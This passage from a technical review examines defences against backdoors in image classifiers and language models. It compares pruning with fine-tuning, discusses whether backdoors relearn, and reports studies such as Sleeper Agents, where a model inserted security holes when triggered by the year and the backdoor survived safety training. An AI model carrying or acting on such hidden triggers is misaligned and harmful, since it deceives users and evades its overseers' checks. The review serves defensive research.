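Relearning is an indirect sign of a leftover backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) examines the neurons directly with a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean network for comparison.

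1. In each layer of the backdoored network, use trigger-activated change to select the neurons most involved in the backdoor.
2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record the outputs of those neurons.
3. Compare the outputs with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two networks represent the same images in equivalent ways.
4. Rescale the similarity in each layer and average over the layers:

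BEC = average of (*S*ᵣ − *S*꜀) / (1 − *S*꜀)

Here *S*ᵣ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks, and *S*꜀ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones. The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network 0. If *S*ᵣ is 0.8 and *S*꜀ is 0.4 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

In 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the coefficient often stayed high when attack success was close to zero. It was lower after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high after FST. They attribute the FST result to the new last layer that FST adds, which breaks the link between the backdoor features and the target class but leaves the features in place. None of the six defences they tested relies on pruning alone.

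They also found that altered versions of the original trigger can revive a backdoor that a defence has silenced. But the same procedure fooled clean networks 62% of the time on average, compared with 79% for repaired ones. Much of the attack's success therefore reflects a weakness that any network has, and only the 17-point difference is evidence of a leftover backdoor.

### Whether deletion lasts longer than retraining

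There is a good argument that pruning should be harder to reverse. Suppose a defender sets the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights of *h*3 to zero. The neuron then outputs zero on every image, triggered or clean, and none of its weights receives a gradient. Ordinary training can't change those weights, so it would have to rebuild the backdoor elsewhere in the network.

The argument fails if pruning removes only part of the backdoor. In the toy network with thirty backdoor neurons, deleting eleven restores the correct answer by a score of 2.5 to 2.4. If the contributions of the remaining nineteen then grow by just over 5%, the network outputs class B again. Some methods also leave pruned neurons able to recover. ANP keeps a pruned neuron's bias, and if the bias is positive, the neuron stays active, so later training could regrow its weights.

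In tests by Min and colleagues, ANP was hardly more durable than the fine-tuning methods. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the average attack success rate after retraining was 83.9% for ANP and 87.3% for FT-SAM. With 10% poisoned, FT-SAM did better, at 78.2% compared with 90.1% for ANP.

Pruning did much better in the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. ANP, RNP and SAU had each reduced the success rates of the same seven attacks to below 20%. After retraining, the average success rate rose to 39% with ANP, 38% with RNP and 77% with SAU.

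The two studies differ most on BadNets, which returned to 100% after ANP in one and to only 3.6% in the other. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points in the first study and by 3.8 points in the second. Heavier pruning may have removed more of the backdoor in the second study, although other differences in the set-up could also be responsible.

The existence coefficient ranks the methods differently again. The table gives averages over the seven attacks for which the 2026 study reports both measures. The study passes the coefficient through a sigmoid, which changes the scale, so the values are best read as a ranking.

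| Defence | Rescaled BEC | Attack success after retraining, % |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.1 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.2 |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.4 |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.6 |

SAU removed nearly as much of the backdoor as BI-BAU and far more than ANP, as measured by the coefficient, yet the networks it repaired relearned the backdoors most easily. One possible reason is that pruning a few channels can break the backdoor's route to the output while most of its neurons keep responding as before. SAU may instead change the responses in a way that a little training can undo. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the table shows that a network with a low coefficient can still relearn a backdoor easily.

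Results for IMS, the pruning method with an invertible mask, also show no clear advantage for deletion. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* tested it in 2025 with altered triggers on traffic-sign networks, using 100 clean images per class. The paper reports that revived attack success stayed below 50% in half of the cases, but its table shows this in only four of ten, with a fifth at 51.0%. Revived attack success averaged 60.4% for IMS, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU.

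SAU's lead is mostly a difference in which wrong label the triggered images receive, since the recovery gap, the shortfall in correctly labelled triggered images, averaged 67% for SAU and 69% for IMS. The published comparison doesn't include a clean network, so it cannot show how much of the revived attack success comes from a leftover backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* finds the backdoor in a few directions of the weight changes, each of which combines many weights. ANP, CLP, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning left intact at least 93% of the squared size of the weight changes along these directions. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, training on 50 poisoned samples restored high attack success. Removing the directions instead of neurons slowed this relearning substantially.

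*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that a similar repair of language-model adapters reduced attack success to zero, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples then raised it to 100%. The original model and a harmless adapter both stayed at zero after the same training. With a more thorough version of the repair, attack success was 48.7% after one epoch and 100% after two.

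## Pruning in vision transformers and language models

Most of the evidence on pruning comes from convolutional image classifiers. Many newer image classifiers and almost all large language models are transformers, which have no convolutional channels, so a defender has to decide what to prune instead.

### What a defender can delete

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, then adds one more token, [CLS], whose final state determines the class. For every token the network keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

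new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

This gives the defender four kinds of parts to prune.

- **Attention heads** move information from one token to another. The outputs of a layer's heads add up, so pruning a head means leaving its term out of the sum. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has about 1,000 heads.
- **Feed-forward neurons** process each token separately. They are the closest equivalent to the neurons of a convolutional network.
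- **Embedding dimensions** are the positions in the list of numbers. Pruning one removes the same position for every token.
- **Whole layers** can go too, because a layer only adds to the state and the network still runs without it.

The scores designed for channels do not carry over directly to transformers. BNP needs stored batch normalisation statistics, but standard transformers compute their normalisation statistics afresh for each token and store none. CLP scores convolutional filters, which transformer layers lack. Fine-Pruning's ranking by average output relies on ReLUs. In models such as Llama, a feed-forward neuron multiplies two signals and its output can be positive or negative, so a neuron with an average near zero may still be very active.

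Pruning single dimensions also has a problem. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that what a transformer has learned need not line up with individual positions in the residual stream. It may lie along a direction that combines many of them.

Suppose the state has two dimensions and a clean picture gives (4, −3). The trigger adds (3, 4), which makes (7, 1). If the defender deletes the second dimension, the clean state becomes (4, 0) and the triggered one (7, 0), so the clean state loses information and part of the trigger's signal remains. The defender can instead remove the direction (0.6, 0.8), along which the trigger acts. The triggered state has a component of 0.6 · 7 + 0.8 · 1 = 5 in that direction, and subtracting 5 · (0.6, 0.8) gives (4, −3) again. The clean state has no component in that direction, so it doesn't change.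 In a real network the two signals would rarely be at exact right angles, so removing the direction would also remove some of the clean signal.

### Vision transformers

In 2025, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* included a preliminary test of IMS on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. IMS trains a mask together with its inverse, and in this test the mask covered the embedding dimensions of each layer. The networks classified German traffic signs, and the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data. The table gives the median accuracy loss, attack success rate and recovery gap, in that order and in percent.

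| Attack | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.0 / 2.2 / 6.3 | 3.5 / 6.9 / 9.8 | 2.0 / 4.9 / 6.9 |
| BPP | 0.8 / 0.0 / 7.3 | 2.2 / 0.1 / 9.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 / 8.3 |
| Input-aware | 3.1 / 67.4 / 67.8 | 2.7 / 73.4 / 73.5 | 1.9 / 67.3 / 67.4 |

IMS disabled the BadNets and BPP backdoors, and the model then classified most triggered images correctly. IMS failed against the input-aware attack, and more clean data did not help, so a shortage of data was probably not the cause. The test covered one dataset and three attacks and had no fine-tuning baseline, so it cannot show whether pruning or fine-tuning works better for vision transformers.

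Karayalçin and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the trigger and looked for a single direction that carries the backdoor. They averaged the difference the trigger makes to the state in a given layer:

*r* = average of (state with trigger − state without)

They scaled *r* to length 1 and removed it from every weight matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream:

new *W* = *W* − *r* · *r*ᵀ · *W*

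After this change, none of those matrices can write anything along *r*. In 33 backdoored ViT-B/16 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only Blended on CIFAR-100 survived, and the success rate of every other attack dropped below 5%. Recovery accuracy rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap between recovery and clean accuracy to the trigger distorting the image.

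These attacks included the input-aware one, so a single direction can carry a backdoor even when the trigger varies from image to image. IMS's failure against that attack is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was inseparable. IMS did not have the trigger and could only delete whole dimensions.

The best layer for an intervention also depends on the trigger. For fixed triggers such as BadNets and Blended, adding the direction to all tokens activated the backdoor from the earliest layers onward. Adding it to the [CLS] token alone worked only in later layers, after the network had moved the trigger's signal to that token.

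### Deleting heads and neurons from language models

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing attention heads to prune without knowing the trigger. It tests them on BERT, which is older and much smaller than most models called LLMs, using the task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the other was a style that imitates the Bible or poetry. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the share of triggered negative sentences classified as positive, both in percent.

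| Repair | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.9 / 41.7 | 92.3 / 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5 / 33.4 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
| Pruning heads with small gradients | 91.6 / 31.7 | 91.3 / 30.3 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 92.7 / 35.5 | 92.8 / 28.1 |

Pruning beat ordinary fine-tuning but barely beat fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. The best pruning result was 1.6 points lower than this baseline for sentence structure and 0.1 points lower for style, while the baseline's standard deviation was almost 4 points in both cases. In the gradient method, Chapagain and colleagues also fine-tuned the model after pruning, with about 60,000 clean sentences available for training, so their results give little reason to think that deleting heads adds anything.

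*ToxScreen* tested pruning on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and others made its answers strongly negative in tone. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of their original level.

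For the negative-tone backdoor, the same pruning cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, a relative drop of 43%, and MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing on a four-option test scores 0.25, so the model lost 0.14 of its 0.33 margin over chance, or 42%. By this measure, the backdoor and the general abilities deteriorated at about the same rate, whereas the compliance backdoor deteriorated somewhat faster than the abilities did.

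After 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy was at chance, but the negative-tone attack still succeeded 61% to 81% of the time. The backdoor may have survived the pruning, or the language model that judged the answers may have misclassified broken text as negative. The experiment had no fine-tuning baseline.

### Locating the backdoor with the trigger in hand

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads responsible for a backdoor. They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserted it while the model processed a clean prompt, and measured how much more probable the attacker's answer became. They then deleted the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed these heads' average outputs and subtracted the resulting vector from the state at one layer. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with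 the vector applied at the layer where it worked best.

| Model and backdoor | No intervention | 32 heads deleted | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, wrong label | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
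| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

According to the abstract, deleting about 3% of the heads lowers attack success by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six backdoors. Subtracting the vector worked better than deleting heads in five cases. The heads therefore contribute to a signal, but intervening on the state can often block that signal more completely than deleting the heads. Yu and colleagues measured attack success but not how well the altered models performed ordinary tasks.

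Deleting individual neurons gave much better results. *SafeSeek* trained two masks on 100 examples, one to keep the clean behaviour and one to isolate the backdoor. The neurons included both attention and feed-forward units. A nonsense phrase triggered refusals, two letters triggered harmful answers, and a poetic style triggered wrong labels.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons deleted, % | Attack success, % | MMLU, % |
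|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong label | 0.14 | 100.0 → 15.2 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong label | 0.08 | 100.0 → 10.9 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

The wrong-label backdoor in Llama was harder to remove than it appears from the table, since it still worked 30.1% of the time on news articles from another source. Removing the refusal backdoor by deleting whole attention heads instead of neurons required deleting 3.6% of the heads, and the attack still succeeded 6.6% of the time.

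This is the strongest evidence that a small set of neurons can carry a language-model backdoor. But finding the neurons requires the trigger, as it does with trigger-activated change in image classifiers, so the result does not show that a defender could find them without it. Fine-tuning worked at least as well as a repair. Attack success also fell close to zero after training all the weights, a small adapter, or only the neurons in the backdoor circuit.

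### A few components or a spread-out direction

Both studies planted their backdoors by briefly training an adapter on 1,000 examples, which may favour compact backdoors. The Gaperon models learned their backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Their triggers are harmless and make the models continue an English prompt in French or German.

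*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that process these triggers with the heads that normally encode the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For example, two groups of ten heads with four in common would have an overlap of 4/16 = 0.25. The backdoor therefore reuses heads that the model needs for ordinary text, and deleting those heads would harm its ability to write in the right language.

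In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the same models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features in the attention and feed-forward outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the models from switching languages.

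Features in the residual stream had more effect. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing selected features cut the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, compared with at most 6 points in layer 26. Strengthening a single feature in layer 15 caused the model to continue in French on up to 95% of prompts without a trigger. A high score for detecting the trigger is therefore a poor guide to what a defender should delete, and any method that ranks neurons by their response to the trigger has this weakness.

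How the attacker labels the poisoned data also affects how many of a backdoor's features are specific to the trigger. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared clean and poisoned versions of Gemma-2-9B with and without the trigger, and classified the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the attacker had changed the labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. When the labels were correct, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the features were also active on clean text.

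One shared feature averaged about 28 on clean text in the clean model and 53 on triggered text in the poisoned one. Deleting this feature would remove something the model uses, but limiting its value can avoid this, as a cap does when it repairs network 2 of the toy example. Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious features to reference values, reducing attack success to at most 10.8% in most tests with changed labels and at most 15.4% in most tests with correct labels. The analysis requires both the trigger and a clean version of the model.

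Some studies find particular attention heads or layers that matter to a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) pruned heads whose attention drifts when a trigger is present. Removing one type of drifting head raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by 22.29%, but the experiment was meant as a diagnosis and not as a defence. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make certain heads attend to text in unusually similar ways, and proposes realigning those heads.

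The layers a backdoor depends on most can also change. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), ablating attention heads in layers 5 and 11 weakened one backdoor most. The paper's defence involves planting a second, known backdoor, and after this step layer 7 became the critical layer.

These results suggest that a limited number of heads or neurons often produce the backdoor signal, which then passes through the model as a direction spread over many dimensions. Whether a defender can safely prune those heads or neurons depends on how much the backdoor reuses components that the model needs for ordinary inputs.

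### Backdoors without a target label

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a defender can test each one as a possible backdoor target. A language model can produce any text, so the defender has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* assumes that the defender knows which behaviour she is worried about but doesn't know the trigger.

Reconstructing the trigger is difficult. Three methods that optimised a prompt to produce the backdoor behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A method that prunes neurons according to their response to such a string could easily delete the wrong ones. Testing single tokens worked better and ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had themselves added the trigger to the list of about 24,000 candidates.

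Measuring success also takes more judgement when answers are long. A program can check for a one-word answer, but *ToxScreen* uses other language models to judge whether a longer answer complies with a harmful request or has a strongly negative tone. If the backdoor is meant to disparage one person, these models count only answers that discuss that person.

Simpler tests that search for set phrases can overstate or understate an attack's success. *Backdoor Collapse* counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it would also count meaningless text from a damaged model. If a backdoor makes the model refuse in fixed words, a test for those exact words would miss a reworded refusal and wrongly count the model as repaired.

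Attack success can also fall because the model has stopped working. In one variant of the *SafeSeek* experiment, attack success fell to zero, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.5% to zero as well.

Recovery accuracy has no exact equivalent for generated text, because a question can have many good answers. *SafeSeek* uses ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, pruning raised this score on triggered prompts from 2.9% to 52.7%, while the pruned model scored 72.1% on clean prompts. The trigger therefore seems to have kept some effect, although a good answer can score low if its wording differs from the reference.

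Evaluations also need to compare attack success with the model's behaviour without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoored Gemma-3-12B complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. A repair that lowered the first figure to 45% would have removed the trigger's effect but left the model unsafe.

A trigger can also be broader than the attacker intended. A backdoor planted with phrases that refer to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. Someone who tested a repair with only the original phrases could miss these other triggers.

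### Whether safety training removes the backdoor

Developers use safety training to make language models refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training also removes backdoors. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Antoun and colleagues still cite the study in 2026 as evidence that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

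The models in *ToxScreen* suggest one reason safety training may not remove a backdoor. They were trained to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger and to refuse the same requests without it. A backdoored OLMo-3-7B complied with 64% of requests with the trigger and 1% without, so learning to refuse ordinary harmful requests doesn't conflict with the backdoor. However, the models learned both behaviours together, so this didn't test whether later safety training would remove a backdoor.

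Later results for specialised repairs are mixed. Zeng and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B with three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Defence | Poisoned data with changed labels | Poisoned data with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | about 90 |
| CROW | 15.6 | about 90 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

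No defence worked well against both kinds of poisoning, and a defender who downloads a model doesn't know which kind was used. Low attack success may also not last, since the language-model adapters relearned their backdoor from five poisoned examples.

None of these studies tested pruning on a leading commercial model of 2026 or repeated the 2024 safety-training experiment on one. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in the pruning tests was Llama-3.3-70B. Antoun and colleagues could not get their sparse autoencoders to train reliably on a 24-billion-parameter model.
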